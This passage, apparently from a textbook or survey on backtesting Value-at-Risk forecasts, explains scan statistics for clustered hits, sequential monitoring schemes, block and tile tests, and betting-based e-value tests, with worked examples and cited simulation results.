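The tester can find the simultaneous limit by simulation, much as with the Monte Carlo p-values:

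1. Simulate a large number of records, each with 1,000 independent hits or non-hits at the stated rate of 5%.
2. Compute all 901 running counts for each record and keep only the largest.
3. Choose the lowest limit that the largest count reaches in no more than 5% of the records.

With 10,000 simulated records, the estimated false-alarm rate of 2.7% has a standard error of about 0.16 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a limit of 14 from one of 13. The same procedure works for any running statistic if the tester keeps the largest value from each record.

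A high running count can also result from a hit rate that is too high throughout the record. If a stated 5% quantile is really an 8% quantile and the hits are independent, more than half of 1,000-day records contain a window with 14 or more hits. To test independence alone, the tester can shuffle the observed hits among the days, as with the exact p-values for LRind, and find the largest running count after each shuffle. With 50 hits in 1,000 days, the 5% limit falls to 13. Fixing the total number of hits makes extreme windows rarer, because each hit inside a window leaves one fewer for the other days.

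### Scan statistics

Statisticians call the largest running count a scan statistic. They were studying its distribution long before anyone applied it to Value-at-Risk, partly because biologists search for unusual concentrations in sequences of amino acids. Because the windows overlap, the exact distribution is hard to calculate, but good approximations exist.

The best-known one comes from Joseph Naus, who in 1982 derived exact probabilities for records of two and three window lengths and extended them to longer records. Let Q₂ be the probability that the count stays below k throughout 2m days, and Q₃ the probability that it does so throughout 3m days. With b(k) for the probability of exactly k hits in m days, F(k) for the probability of k or fewer, and F′(k) for the same probability in m − 1 days,

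Q₂ = F(k−1)² − (k−1) b(k) F(k−2) + mp b(k) F′(k−3).

The formula for Q₃ is longer but uses the same ingredients. The ratio Q₃/Q₂ is the probability that the count stays below k for another m days, given that it has done so for 2m days. Naus's approximation assumes that this probability is the same for every further stretch of m days. For a record of L window lengths, this gives

P(largest count < k) ≈ Q₂ × (Q₃/Q₂)^(L−2).

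In the example, L is 10. For k = 14, Q₂ is 0.99645 and Q₃ is 0.99351, which gives 0.9731, so the false-alarm probability is 2.7%. *Corrected Discrete Approximations for the Conditional and Unconditional Distributions* (2016) describes Naus's method as accurate, although the method relies on a Markov property that holds only approximately.

Amărioarei (2012), in *Approximation for the distribution of extremes of one dependent stationary sequences*, proved a bound on the error of a closely related formula that uses the same two probabilities. The proof groups the windows into successive blocks and takes the largest count in each. Only neighbouring blocks share any days, so the maxima of blocks further apart are independent. For k = 14, this formula also gives 2.7%, with an error of at most 0.02 percentage points.

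Fang and Siegmund (2014), in *Poisson Approximation for Two Scan Statistics with Rates of Convergence*, give an approximation that is simple enough for a pocket calculator. For a record of T days, the probability that some window has at least k hits is about 1 − e^(−λ), with

λ = (T − m + 1) × b(k) × (k/m − p).

The first two factors give the expected number of windows with exactly k hits. The third, k/m − p, corrects for the overlap between windows. When a window with k hits moves forward one day, the day that leaves was a hit with probability of about k/m, and the day that enters is a hit with probability p. The count is more likely to fall than to rise, and k/m − p is approximately the probability that it falls on that move and does not soon return to k. Multiplying by this factor counts only the last window in each group, so λ is the expected number of separate clusters rather than of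 dates.

For k = 14, λ is 901 × 0.000327 × 0.09 = 0.0266, so the false-alarm probability is 2.6%. An older approximation that Fang and Siegmund discuss omits the correction and uses the expected number of windows with k or more hits. It gives 34% here. The corrected formula is less accurate for low limits. For k = 10, it gives 53% instead of 59%.

The same paper's formula for unbroken runs shows that about 24% of correct records contain 100 consecutive days without a hit. The LRuc of such a window is 10.26, so the simultaneous 5% critical value of the two-sided running LRuc must be above 10.26, compared with 3.84 for a single window. The running LRuc therefore cannot detect a shortage of hits at all. Its upper limit is the same as that of the running count, because 13 hits give an LRuc of only 9.5 and 14 give 11.7. A tester who cares about overcautious forecasts needs a separate lower limit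 or a longer window.

Glaz and Naus (1991), in *Tight Bounds and Approximations for Scan Statistic Probabilities for Discrete Data*, point out that the largest window count stays below k for T days exactly when the waiting time until the first count of k exceeds T. One calculation therefore gives both the false-alarm probability over a fixed period and the distribution of the time to the first false alarm. Suppose a bank with a correct 1% forecast counts its hits every day over the last 250 days, the window used in the Basel rule. The probability of five or more hits is 10.8% in any one window, but Naus's approximation gives about 59% for at least one such window within 1,000 days.

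### Monitoring forecasts as they arrive

A simultaneous limit computed in advance can serve as an alarm. The tester fixes the window length and the length of the monitoring period, simulates the limit, and then updates the statistic every day. The tester rejects the forecasts as soon as the statistic reaches the limit. The probability of a false alarm over the whole period stays at the chosen level.

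Hoga and Demetrescu (2023), in *Monitoring Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall Forecasts*, develop such procedures for VaR and for expected shortfall, the average loss on days when the loss exceeds the VaR. They object that ordinary backtests require all the data beforehand and do not show when the forecasts went wrong. De la Pena and Rivera, in *Dynamic backtesting of value-at-risk models under regime change*, make a related complaint. When banks' hits became unusually frequent during the market turmoil of 2007, risk managers tended to regard them as temporary and kept trusting their models. De la Pena and Rivera propose a sequential test over moving windows in which the decision depends on the hits in past periods as well as the current one.

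One part of Hoga and Demetrescu's approach measures coverage and another measures spacing. The coverage part compares the number of hits with the expected number. The spacing part adds up the squares of the gaps between hits, including the gaps before the first hit and after the last. If k days contain s hits and the hits are independent, Hoga and Demetrescu's *Electronic Companion for “Monitoring Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall Forecasts”* shows that the expected square of each gap is

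(k + 1)(2k − s + 2) / ((s + 1)(s + 2)).

Five hits in 100 days leave six gaps, whose squares should add up to about 2,840 if the hits are independent. The sum is about 1,700 if the hits are spaced as evenly as possible, and about 4,700 if they fall on five consecutive days in the middle. Hoga and Demetrescu divide the sum by the probability of the number of hits, so an unusual number of hits also raises the spacing part of the statistic. They also derived limits for very long records, but found these a poor guide in practice because records are too short relative to the coverage rate.

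Dimitriadis and Hoga (2026), in *Systemic Risk Surveillance*, adapted this approach and put the two parts on a common scale. Their coverage part is the absolute difference between the window's hit rate and p. Their spacing part is the Gini coefficient of the durations, described in the previous section. They subtract from each part its mean under the null and divide by its standard deviation, both of which they find by simulation. The detector is a weighted average,

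detector(T) = a × coverage(T) + (1 − a) × spacing(T),

usually with a = 0.5. A larger a makes it more sensitive to a wrong hit rate, and a smaller one to uneven spacing. Too many and too few hits both raise the coverage part, but only clustering raises the spacing part, because evenly spaced hits do not concern a risk manager.

The two parts respond to the same cluster at different times. In a 100-day window with p = 5%, the number of hits differs from five by 1.71 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.35. When the window covers exactly the busy stretch with 20 hits, the coverage part is (15 − 1.71)/1.35, or about 9.8. The spacing part may be close to zero or negative, since the hits are spread over the whole window. The spacing was much more uneven earlier, when the window covered 50 quiet days and 50 busy ones.

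#### Several banks at once

Dimitriadis and Hoga designed their scheme for systemic risk, the danger that banks get into trouble together. Besides the market's VaR, they monitor a CoVaR forecast for each bank, which is the quantile of the bank's loss on days when the market's loss exceeds its VaR. If both quantiles are at the 95% level, the market has a hit on 5% of days, and the market and a bank have a joint hit on 5% of those, or 0.25% of all days. Under the null, the joint hits are again independent with a known probability, so the tester can simulate them.

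The null hypothesis does not determine how the joint hits of different banks depend on one another, so Dimitriadis and Hoga use a version of the Bonferroni correction. They add the false-alarm probabilities of all the detectors and subtract the probability that the market's detector and a bank's detector both raise an alarm, which they can simulate. This gives an upper bound on the probability of any false alarm. With a single bank, the bound is exact apart from the jumps in a discrete statistic.

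They tested the scheme with 5,000 simulated samples of 1,000 days, a 250-day window and a nominal false-alarm rate of 10%. For samples with correct forecasts, the table gives the percentage in which at least one detector raised an alarm.

| Banks monitored | Quantiles at the 90% level | Quantiles at the 95% level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 9.6 |
| 2 | 10.3 | 9.3 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 8.4 | 6.4 |

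The rates above 10% are within simulation error. With ten banks the scheme is somewhat too conservative, but much less so than a correction for eleven detectors might suggest. False alarms were spread fairly evenly across the market and the banks.

These figures are for forecasts from the true model with known parameters. When Dimitriadis and Hoga estimated the parameters from 1,000 earlier days, the alarm rate rose to as much as 20%, even though the model was of the right kind and nothing in the market had changed. They consider this correct, because a forecast with estimation error is not an ideal forecast. But it is a problem for a user who wants to know whether the model has broken down, because some of the alarms will come from ordinary estimation error.

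In the simulations that measured power, volatility and correlations became more persistent partway through the sample while the forecaster kept the old parameters. The scheme detected changes more often when they were larger or came earlier. The VaR detector usually raised an alarm first, probably because it has many more hits than the CoVaR detectors.

#### US banks in four periods

Dimitriadis and Hoga then applied the scheme to Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo, using an index of financial shares as the market. They monitored four periods of 1,000 trading days each, again with a 250-day window and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The period from 2013 to 2016 was calm, and the others included the 2008 financial crisis, the start of the COVID-19 pandemic and the US tariff announcements of April 2025. The forecasts came from two models with changing volatility.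 The simpler model assumes normal distributions and constant correlations between the banks and the market, while the other allows fat tails and changing correlations.

Neither model's forecasts caused an alarm in the calm period. The simpler model's forecasts caused alarms in all three turbulent periods, and these came from the CoVaR detectors. A scheme that monitored only the market's VaR would have missed them. In the financial crisis the alarm came from Wells Fargo, which Dimitriadis and Hoga attribute to its heavy dependence on mortgage lending. For the more flexible model, only the VaR detector raised an alarm, after the start of the pandemic. (The paper's introduction says that this model's forecasts cannot be rejected, but its results show otherwise.)

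The alarms are good evidence that the simpler model failed, but weaker evidence of clustering. At a rate of 0.25%, a 250-day window should contain about 0.6 joint hits, so even a handful is far too many. The coverage part of the test may then cause an alarm on its own. Looking at the coverage and independence parts separately gives a better indication of whether the hits were clustered.

The scheme also controls the false-alarm rate only for the period over which its limit was simulated, such as 1,000 days, whereas some other tests remain valid however long monitoring continues. The first full window ends on day 250, so the scheme cannot raise an alarm during the first year.

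### Counts in separate blocks

The tester can also avoid the overlap by cutting the record into H separate blocks of B days. Under the null, the miss counts y₁ to y_H are independent, and each has a binomial distribution. Clustering makes the counts vary more from block to block than the binomial distribution implies.

Dumitrescu and colleagues built their own interval-forecast test on this idea. For each block they compute two quantities that have mean zero if the count has the right binomial distribution:

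P₁ = (Bp − y) / √(Bp(1 − p)),

P₂ = [(y − Bp)² − (1 − 2p)(y − Bp) − Bp(1 − p)] / [p(1 − p) √(2B(B − 1))].

P₁ measures whether the count has the right mean, and P₂ adds a check of its variance. The joint statistic is

J = [(sum of P₁)² + (sum of P₂)²] / H,

and with many blocks it approximately follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom. The test can include further quantities of this kind, but two or three gave the best power. If the tester estimates the hit rate from the data instead of using p, the test checks independence alone, with one degree of freedom fewer.

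Suppose that in the example the busy stretch coincides with one of ten 100-day blocks. That block has 20 hits and the others have three or four. The sum of P₁ is zero, because the total is exactly right, and J is about 94, compared with a 5% critical value of 5.99. If the busy stretch falls half in one block and half in the next, each of the two has about 12 hits and J drops to about 13. The test still rejects, but it could miss a weaker cluster split by a block boundary, a problem that a running window avoids.

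The square of a block's count contains the product I_t × I_s for every pair of days in the block, so J is sensitive to dependence between hits up to B − 1 days apart. Dumitrescu and colleagues note that with blocks of two days, the test is close to Christoffersen's joint test.

A simulation study compared J with the Markov test on returns with changing volatility, using forecasts by historical simulation with a 250-day window. Both tests used simulated critical values. With 1,000 days of data and 100-day blocks, J rejected the 5% forecasts in 82% of samples and the Markov test in 42%. For 1% forecasts the figures were 65% and 38%. Even with chi-square critical values and 25-day blocks, J rejected correct forecasts between 4.7% and 6.7% of the time in records of 250 to 1,500 days. J also has the advantage that it can be computed for any record, including one without hits.

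Dumitrescu and colleagues used a linear model to forecast intervals for the S&P 500 in the 1950s and the Japanese Nikkei index around 1990, deliberately choosing periods in which such a model was clearly wrong. The block test rejected independence for both series, while the Markov test rejected it for neither. Because the periods were chosen this way and each evaluation used only 250 days, the example shows that the block test can detect such a fault but not how often it would in ordinary use.

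### Tiles in time and probability

*Tile test for back-testing risk evaluation* (Zumbach, 2020) extends the block method from hits to the whole forecast distribution. For each day, Zumbach computes the probability that the forecast gave to a return no higher than the actual one. If the forecasts are correct, these probabilities are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so they should fill a rectangle evenly when plotted against time. The tile test divides the rectangle into blocks of time and eight equal bands of probability, counts the points in each tile, and computes the standard deviation of the counts around their expected values. Hits against a 5% quantile would correspond to using two bands, one below 0.05 and one above.

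Zumbach repeats the test with blocks ranging from about a month to the whole record. Short blocks mainly reveal forecasts that react too slowly to changing volatility, while long blocks mainly reveal a distribution with the wrong shape. The critical values come from 500 simulated records for each choice of blocks.

The data were ten stock indexes from 1993 to April 2020 and six exchange rates from 1990 to May 2020. For the stock indexes, the test rejected historical simulation with a 500-day window at almost every tile length. The forecasts for some indexes passed, but only with tiles longer than about five years. A method that divides past returns by their estimated volatility and rescales them to the current volatility did much better.

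It did suspiciously well with long tiles, where its points were more evenly spread than random points would be. Zumbach traced this to the 500-day sample from which the method takes its quantiles. A large loss enters the sample and makes the next forecasts slightly more cautious, so errors in one direction tend to produce errors in the other. To allow for this, Zumbach simulated returns with constant volatility, forecast them from a trailing sample of the same length, and used the results as a new benchmark. Against this benchmark, the test rejected historical simulation for every stock index at every tile length, while the rescaled method still passed for most of them.

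Zumbach averages the p-values across series and calls the result the probability that the method is correct. A p-value is not that probability, and an average of p-values is not a p-value, so only the results for individual series have a clear interpretation.

### Choosing the window length

A short window can detect a brief burst of hits because it includes few ordinary days, while a long window can detect a small but lasting rise in the hit rate because chance variation is smaller relative to a larger count. The table compares three window lengths for 1,000 days of 5% forecasts. The third column gives the simultaneous 5% limit. The fourth gives the average count in a window that contains a burst of eight hits in 20 days, with the usual hit rate on the other days. The last gives the probability that some window reaches the limit within a 250-day period with a 10% hit rate.

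| Window (days) | Expected hits | Limit | Average count with the burst | Chance of detecting a year at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.25 | 7 | 8.3 | 27% |
| 100 | 5 | 14 | 12 | 50% |
| 250 | 12.5 | 24 | 19.5 | 61% |

The 25-day window always detects the burst, while the longer windows usually fail to detect it. The longer windows are better at detecting the year with twice the nominal hit rate.

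Published comparisons tend to favour fairly short windows. Hoga and Demetrescu simulated windows of 25, 50 and 100 days. The two shorter windows detected faulty VaR forecasts about equally well and the 100-day window did worse, so they prefer 50 days. For the block test, Dumitrescu and colleagues found the highest power with blocks of 20 to 40 days and recommend 25. Both results depend on the kind of fault simulated, and neither study examined a slow drift over several years. With 1% forecasts, a 25-day window contains a hit only about one time in five, so its count can take very few values, which makes the limit crude.

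A tester who does not know what kind of fault to expect can use several window lengths at once, but should choose them before seeing the hits, as with the number of days in Pajhede's test. *Discrete, Continuous and Conditional Multiple Window Scan Statistics* (Wu, Glaz and Fu, 2013) shows how to calculate the exact distribution for several windows together, and the power against bursts and Markov dependence. The tester can also use simulation, computing the p-value of the largest count for each window length, keeping the smallest, and comparing it with the smallest p-values from simulated records put through the same procedure.

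## A likelihood ratio that can be checked every day

The simultaneous limits for running windows hold only up to an end date that the tester fixes beforehand. A likelihood ratio needs no end date if the tester chooses the alternative hypothesis before seeing each outcome. The tester can then check the result every day and stop at any time, and the probability of ever rejecting a correct forecast stays below the chosen level.

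### Why daily checks break LRind

The p-value of LRind assumes that the tester computes it once, on a date that does not depend on the hits. Suppose the first two hits of a correct 5% forecast fall on days 20 and 21. LRind is 5.17 at the end of day 21, so a tester who recomputes it daily and rejects above 3.84 would reject the forecast. In a test computed once over 1,000 days, a single pair like this would have little effect on LRind.

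The second hit comes the day after the first with a probability of 5%. If it does, and it falls on day 12 or later, LRind immediately passes 3.84. This kind of false alarm occurs in 3% of records, so the first two hits alone produce more than half of the false alarms that a nominal 5% test allows.

As with the running count, each further daily check adds another chance of a false rejection. Even if a statistic with one degree of freedom followed its chi-square distribution exactly, ten equally spaced checks at the 5% level would reject a true null about 19% of the time. Dimitriadis and Hoga warn that if the tester repeats an ordinary backtest indefinitely, the probability of rejecting a correct forecast approaches one.

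The problem comes from estimating π01 and π11 from the same outcomes used to test independence. The best-fitting chain always makes those outcomes at least as probable as independence does, so the likelihood ratio is never below 1 and is often above it. Its average under the null therefore exceeds 1.

### A fair bet on each day

Suppose instead that each evening the tester writes down a probability q_t of a hit the next day, using only what is known by then. The evidence M starts at 1. Each day the tester multiplies M by q_t/p if there is a hit and by (1 − q_t)/(1 − p) if there is not. Each factor is the probability of that day's outcome under the alternative divided by its probability under the null, so M is still a likelihood ratio.

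If the forecasts are correct, the expected factor is

p × q_t/p + (1 − p) × (1 − q_t)/(1 − p) = q_t + 1 − q_t = 1.

The expected value of M tomorrow therefore equals its value today, whatever has happened so far and whatever q_t the tester chose. A process with this property is a martingale. If it also starts at 1 and never becomes negative, it is a test martingale.

One can also read M as the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against the forecaster at odds that are fair if the forecaster is right. *Bet on Features* (Antonov, Pibernik and colleagues, 2026) writes the daily factor as 1 + λ_t(I_t − p), where λ_t is the stake. The stake (q_t − p)/(p(1 − p)) gives the same two factors as above. If q_t is the true probability of a hit, no other stake gives a higher expected increase in the logarithm of the money.

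A gambler in a fair game is unlikely ever to become rich. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that

P(M reaches 1/α on any day) ≤ α.

To see why, let the gambler stop on the first day that M reaches 1/α, or on day T if that comes first. The game is fair, so the expected money at stopping is still 1. The gambler has at least 1/α if M has reached that level and at least zero otherwise, so the probability of reaching it by day T is at most α. This holds for every T, so it also holds without a time limit. *On E-Backtesting* (Oestmann and Dickhaus, 2026) describes Ville's inequality as a generalization of Markov's inequality, which bounds the probability that M is at least 1/α on a single date.

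A value of M is an e-value, a non-negative quantity whose expected value under the null is at most 1. An e-process is a sequence that keeps this property on whatever date the tester stops.

### The test step by step

For a 5% forecast and a Markov alternative, the tester can estimate the two probabilities from the transitions seen so far:

π̂01 = (T01 + 1) / (T00 + T01 + 20),

π̂11 = (T11 + 1) / (T10 + T11 + 20).

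The added 1 and 20 act like 20 earlier days with one hit among them. Both estimates therefore start at 5%, where the factors equal 1 and the tester bets nothing. The test then runs as follows:

1. Set M to 1 and all four counts to zero.
2. Each evening, compute the estimates. Let q be π̂11 if today had a hit and π̂01 if it did not.
3. The next day, multiply M by q/0.05 if there is a hit and by (1 − q)/0.95 if there is not.
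4. Only then add the new transition to the counts.
5. Reject the forecasts if M has reached 20, for the 5% level, or 100, for the 1% level. Otherwise return to step 2.

Swapping steps 3 and 4 would let each outcome influence the bet on itself and would destroy the guarantee, as it does for LRind.

Once the estimates have reached 4.4% and 16%, the values in the clustered record of 50 hits, the one-day factors are these:

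| | No hit today | Hit today |
|---|---|---|
| No hit yesterday | 1.006 | 0.88 |
| Hit yesterday | 0.88 | 3.2 |

The evidence against independence more than triples when a hit occurs the day after another hit. An isolated hit reduces the evidence twice, first on the day it occurs and again the next day, when there is no hit.

### What daily checking costs

Suppose first that the tester fixes π01 at 4.4% and π11 at 16% from the start instead of estimating them. M then ends at about 89 for the clustered record, which exceeds the 5% limit of 20 but not the 1% limit of 100. LRind does reject independence at the 1% level, with a chi-square p-value of 0.003.

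These two probabilities fit the record best, so no other fixed pair would have given a higher final ratio. The joint test, LRcc, has the same limits of 20 and 100, but it lets the tester choose the best-fitting chain afterwards, whereas here the tester has to guess it in advance. A wrong guess can make the ratio much lower, as the next table shows. In each row, π01 is set to keep the average hit rate at 5%.

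| π11 fixed in advance | Final value of M |
|---|---|
| 10% | 34 |
| 16% | 89 |
| 20% | 65 |
| 30% | 3.2 |
| 50% | 0.000002 |

Estimating the probabilities as the data arrive avoids the risk of a very bad guess, but M ends lower than it would with a good guess. With the estimates in the step-by-step test, M ends at only 1.6. With a record twice as long and the same frequencies, it would end at about 66.

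Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2021), in *Testing exchangeability*, instead add ½ to the number of hits and 1 to the number of days, so their first estimate is 50%, which is far too high for rare hits. With those estimates, the likelihood ratio for the clustered record ends at about 0.26. Estimating the probabilities from the data weakens the evidence only modestly in the long run. Ramdas and colleagues show that it divides the evidence by a factor of order t after t days, while the likelihood ratio grows exponentially if the hits follow a Markov chain.

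As a compromise, the tester can split the initial money among a few guesses, because an average of test martingales is also a test martingale. A tester who puts a quarter on each of the chains with π11 at 10%, 20%, 30% and 50% ends with about 25 and rejects at the 5% level. The final amount is always at least a quarter of what the tester would have had by putting all the money on the best of the four guesses.

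The order of events also matters, because the test rejects as soon as M reaches the limit. If the last 100 days of the clustered record contain five isolated hits, those days halve the likelihood ratio. The ratio for the fixed chain with 16% must therefore have been about 176 before them, and the 1% test would already have rejected.

The opposite case is a forecaster who starts well and later fails. For the fixed chain with 16%, M typically falls to about 0.04 during 1,000 days of correct forecasts. If the hits then begin to cluster as in that chain, M takes more than 700 days on average to return to 1. Splitting the initial money among several copies of the test that start in different years reduces this delay.

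Dimitriadis and Hoga object that these tests, though valid indefinitely, are often too conservative. One reason is that Ville's bound covers all future dates, most of which the tester will never reach. Another is that M usually jumps past the limit instead of hitting it exactly, so the true probability of a false alarm is below α even over an unlimited period.

#### Bets that look back further

The bet can also depend on outcomes before yesterday's. In the earlier example of ten hits against a 1% forecast, one every fourth day, suppose the tester bets on a 20% chance of a hit on each of the five days after a hit and does not bet otherwise. Three days without a hit followed by a hit then multiply M by 0.81³ × 20, or about 10.6. M passes 100 at the third hit, eight days after the first, and ends above 500 million. Betting on a 5% chance instead would still bring it to about 500,000.

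The tester still has to test for the right pattern. Ramdas and colleagues give the example of a sequence that alternates between two hits and two days without one. It is perfectly predictable from the last two days, but all four transitions are equally common, so their first-order test cannot detect the pattern and its evidence shrinks to zero. They extend the test to chains in which each day depends on the last k days. Learning the probabilities then reduces the evidence by a factor whose logarithm is about 2^(k−1) × ln t. This logarithm is sixteen times as large for k = 5 as for k = 1, which is far too much when hits are rare. Betting with the two probabilities of Pajhede's test instead keeps the reduction at the first-order level.

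### When the hit rate is unknown

The denominator of M is the probability of the outcomes at the stated rate p, so M, like LRcc, also responds to a wrong hit rate. In the earlier record of 80 scattered hits, where 50 were expected, the learning version of the test ends at about 101, compared with 1.6 for the clustered record. Testing independence alone, as LRind does, requires a null hypothesis that allows any constant hit rate.

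That null is closely related to exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the same zeros and ones is equally probable. An infinite exchangeable sequence of hits behaves as if someone had drawn a hit rate at random and then generated independent hits at that rate. A sequential test that is valid for independent hits at every rate is therefore also valid for all exchangeable sequences.

Ramdas and colleagues prove that no test martingale can work here. For a sequence of zeros and ones, each bet multiplies the gambler's money by f₁ if there is a hit the next day and by f₀ if there isn't. The bet must not be favourable at any hit rate π, so π f₁ + (1 − π) f₀ can't exceed 1. Letting π approach 1 gives f₁ ≤ 1, and letting it approach 0 gives f₀ ≤ 1. The gambler therefore can't make money on any sequence of hits.

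Their solution is to divide by the highest likelihood that any constant rate can give:

R_T = (likelihood of the record under the learned Markov chain) / L(π̂).

The denominator is at least as large as the likelihood at the true rate, so R never exceeds the test martingale that uses the true rate. Its expected value is therefore at most 1 whenever the tester stops, which makes R an e-process, though it is not a martingale. Ramdas and colleagues prove that the test eventually rejects independence for any Markov chain whose successive states are dependent, provided the chain cannot get stuck in one state.

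With the estimates from the step-by-step test, the record of 80 scattered hits gives about 0.03 instead of 101, so the excess of hits no longer counts as evidence, but clustering is no easier to detect. In the exact form that Ramdas and colleagues propose, R is about 0.14 for the clustered record.

Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman (2021), in *Conformal testing*, get around the impossibility result by betting on random numbers derived from the hits. At the end of day n, with k hits so far, they draw a random number between 0 and k/n if that day had a hit, and between k/n and 1 if it did not. When the hits are exchangeable, these numbers are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the hit rate. A gambler who sees only the numbers can therefore bet on them at fair odds. Clustered hits produce runs of low numbers, from which the gambler can profit.

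Vovk and colleagues simulated two chains. In the weaker one, a one followed a one with a probability of 60% and a zero with a probability of 40%; in the other, the probabilities were 90% and 10%. Their method came close to the likelihood ratio of a tester who knows the chain. On 1,000 observations of the weaker chain, it did better than the process of Ramdas and colleagues, but Vovk and colleagues point out that the comparison is unequal, because they gave their method the true probabilities while the other has to work against every Markov chain. Ones also made up half of the data, so the experiment provides little evidence about hits at a rate of 5% or 1%. A later paper, *An optimality property of the Bayes-Kelly algorithm* (2024), notes that theoretical results on the efficiency of such tests exist only for "toy binary situations".

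### E-backtesting

Wang, Wang and Ziegel (2025), in *E-backtesting*, developed the betting approach into a procedure for bank supervisors. For a quantile forecast, the e-value of a single day is I_t/p, which for a 5% forecast is 20 on a day with a hit and 0 on any other. The tester invests a fraction λ_t of the money in this bet and keeps the rest:

M_t = M_{t−1} × (1 − λ_t + λ_t I_t/p).

With λ_t at 11.6%, the factors are again 3.2 and 0.88. But λ_t can't be negative, so the tester can only bet on more hits than the bank has promised. The null is therefore wider, and holds if the probability of a hit is at most p every day. A bank that overstates its risk satisfies the null and should pass, which suits a regulator concerned about too little capital. For a two-sided test, Wang and colleagues suggest averaging this process with a second one for bets on too few hits.

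The choice of λ_t determines whether the test can detect clustering. Wang and colleagues propose three rules:

- GREE picks the fraction that would have made the money grow fastest on the past e-values. For quantiles this is (past hit rate − p)/(1 − p), or zero if the past rate is below p.
- GREL does the same after comparing past losses with today's threshold instead of the thresholds in force at the time.
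- GREM, the recommended default, splits the money equally between the other two.

None of these rules takes account of whether there was a hit the day before. If hits cluster but their average rate is right, GREE would hardly bet at all. GREL has a better chance of detecting the clustering if it uses only recent losses, because many losses in a turbulent month will exceed a threshold that has been slow to adjust. The general procedure allows any λ_t chosen in advance, including the Markov bet.

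To test how much this matters, Antonov and colleagues simulated hits from Markov chains with the right average rate and followed each sequence for up to 1,460 days at the 1% level. A bettor who ignored the previous day's outcome usually failed to reject the null hypothesis, or rejected it only near the end of the sequence, while one who used that outcome rejected it quickly for many combinations of hit rate and dependence.

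The limits in e-backtesting are lower than those of ordinary tests. Wang and colleagues use 2, 5 and 10 to mark minor, substantial and strong evidence. Ville's inequality guarantees only that the corresponding false alarm rates stay below 50%, 20% and 10%, though they report that the actual rates are usually much lower in moderate-sized samples. In a 2026 article, Ruodu Wang, one of the three coauthors, suggests using such limits to define coloured zones, from green for no action to red for rejection. Unlike the Basel zones, these could reflect the timing of hits, if the bets depend on it.

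Much of the newest work concerns expected shortfall. Oestmann and Dickhaus study how many days the procedure needs to detect a bank that understates its expected shortfall. *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (Wang and Yu, 2026) removes the need for a VaR forecast alongside the expected shortfall forecast.

For quantiles, Antonov and colleagues extend the bets to information outside the hit sequence, much as Engle and Manganelli did with regression. Their bettor learns each day which known facts help predict a hit. On 1,000 simulated series with correct forecasts, the false-alarm rate was close to the nominal 5%. They then tested forecasts that Chronos-2, a general-purpose forecasting model, made of daily sales at 1,115 Rossmann drugstores. A bettor who considered only the average hit rate rarely rejected the forecasts for quantiles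 near the middle of the distribution. Bettors who knew whether a promotion was running, or whether it was a Saturday, rejected them far more often.

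## Dependence created by how the forecasts are made

Hits can depend on one another even when the forecaster has missed no change in risk. This can happen when forecast periods overlap, when thresholds are taken from recent outcomes, or when a rule moves the threshold after every hit. Errors in a model's estimated parameters can also make the usual critical values wrong. A tester who overlooks these effects may blame a good forecaster for clustered hits or pass a bad one.

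### Forecast periods that overlap

Suppose a bank forecasts its loss over the next ten trading days and makes a new forecast every day. Two consecutive forecasts share nine of their ten daily returns, and a single day with a very large loss falls within the periods of ten forecasts. Misses therefore come in runs, even when the forecasts are good.

Correct forecasts for h days ahead can have dependent hits only if they are made at most h − 1 days apart. For example, the bank learns the outcome of a ten-day forecast ten days after making it. A correct forecast made on that day or later takes the outcome into account, so its probability of a hit is p whether or not the earlier forecast had one. Forecasts made in between cannot take the outcome into account, so their hits can depend on it.

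The next table shows how strong the dependence is for correct 5% forecasts of a ten-day return when daily returns are independent and normally distributed.

| Days between the two forecasts | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily returns in common | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Chance of a second hit after a first | 64% | 39% | 24% | 14% | 7% | 5% |

With 1,000 such forecasts, LRind would typically be about 150, compared with 8.97 for the clustered record in the section on Markov tests. Because hits come in runs, the variance of their number is also about 5.5 times what it would be if they were independent, so a count test with a nominal 5% level rejects roughly 40% of correct forecasters.

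The simplest remedy is to keep only every tenth forecast, so that no two periods overlap. This gives ten possible subsamples, one for each starting day, and using only one ignores most of the forecasts. The tester can instead test all ten with a Bonferroni correction, which is valid however the subsamples depend on one another. The null hypothesis does not determine that dependence.

Splitting the record leaves very little data for each test. A record of 1,000 days gives ten subsamples of 100 forecasts, each with five expected hits at a coverage rate of 5% and only one at 1%. To keep the overall significance level at 5%, each subsample is tested at 0.5%, and at 5% coverage a one-sided count test then rejects at 12 hits or more. A forecaster with twice the promised hit rate reaches 12 hits in a given subsample only about 30% of the time.

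A second remedy keeps all the forecasts and corrects the variance. Barendse, Kole and van Dijk (2019), in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall in the Presence of Estimation Error*, add the covariances between outcomes up to h − 1 days apart. For the hit count, the variance per forecast becomes

p(1 − p) + 2 × [Cov(I_t, I_{t+1}) + … + Cov(I_t, I_{t+h−1})].

The tester estimates these covariances from the record, which is hard when hits are rare. A test for clustering must also exclude the hits of the last h − 1 forecasts from its predictors, because they were not yet known when the forecast was made.

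Simulation is a third possibility, but it requires a model of the returns. Zumbach simulated normal daily returns, added them up over h days and applied the tile test to every overlapping period. The chance fluctuations in the test statistic grew as about h^0.25 to h^0.3, or by a factor of 1.8 to 2.0 for ten-day forecasts. A first estimate had put the growth at the square root of h, a factor of 3.2, so the overlapping periods do add information. *Calibration of VaR models with overlapping data* similarly adjusts the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between an observed and a predicted distribution.

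#### One-year horizons

The problem is worst for insurers. The European Union's Solvency II rules require them to calculate a one-year VaR at the 0.5% level, a loss they should exceed once in 200 years. Loois (2015), in *Backtesting solvency II value-at-risk models using a rolling horizon*, points out that an accurate backtest would need several times 200 years of data. Testers therefore often use rolling one-year periods.

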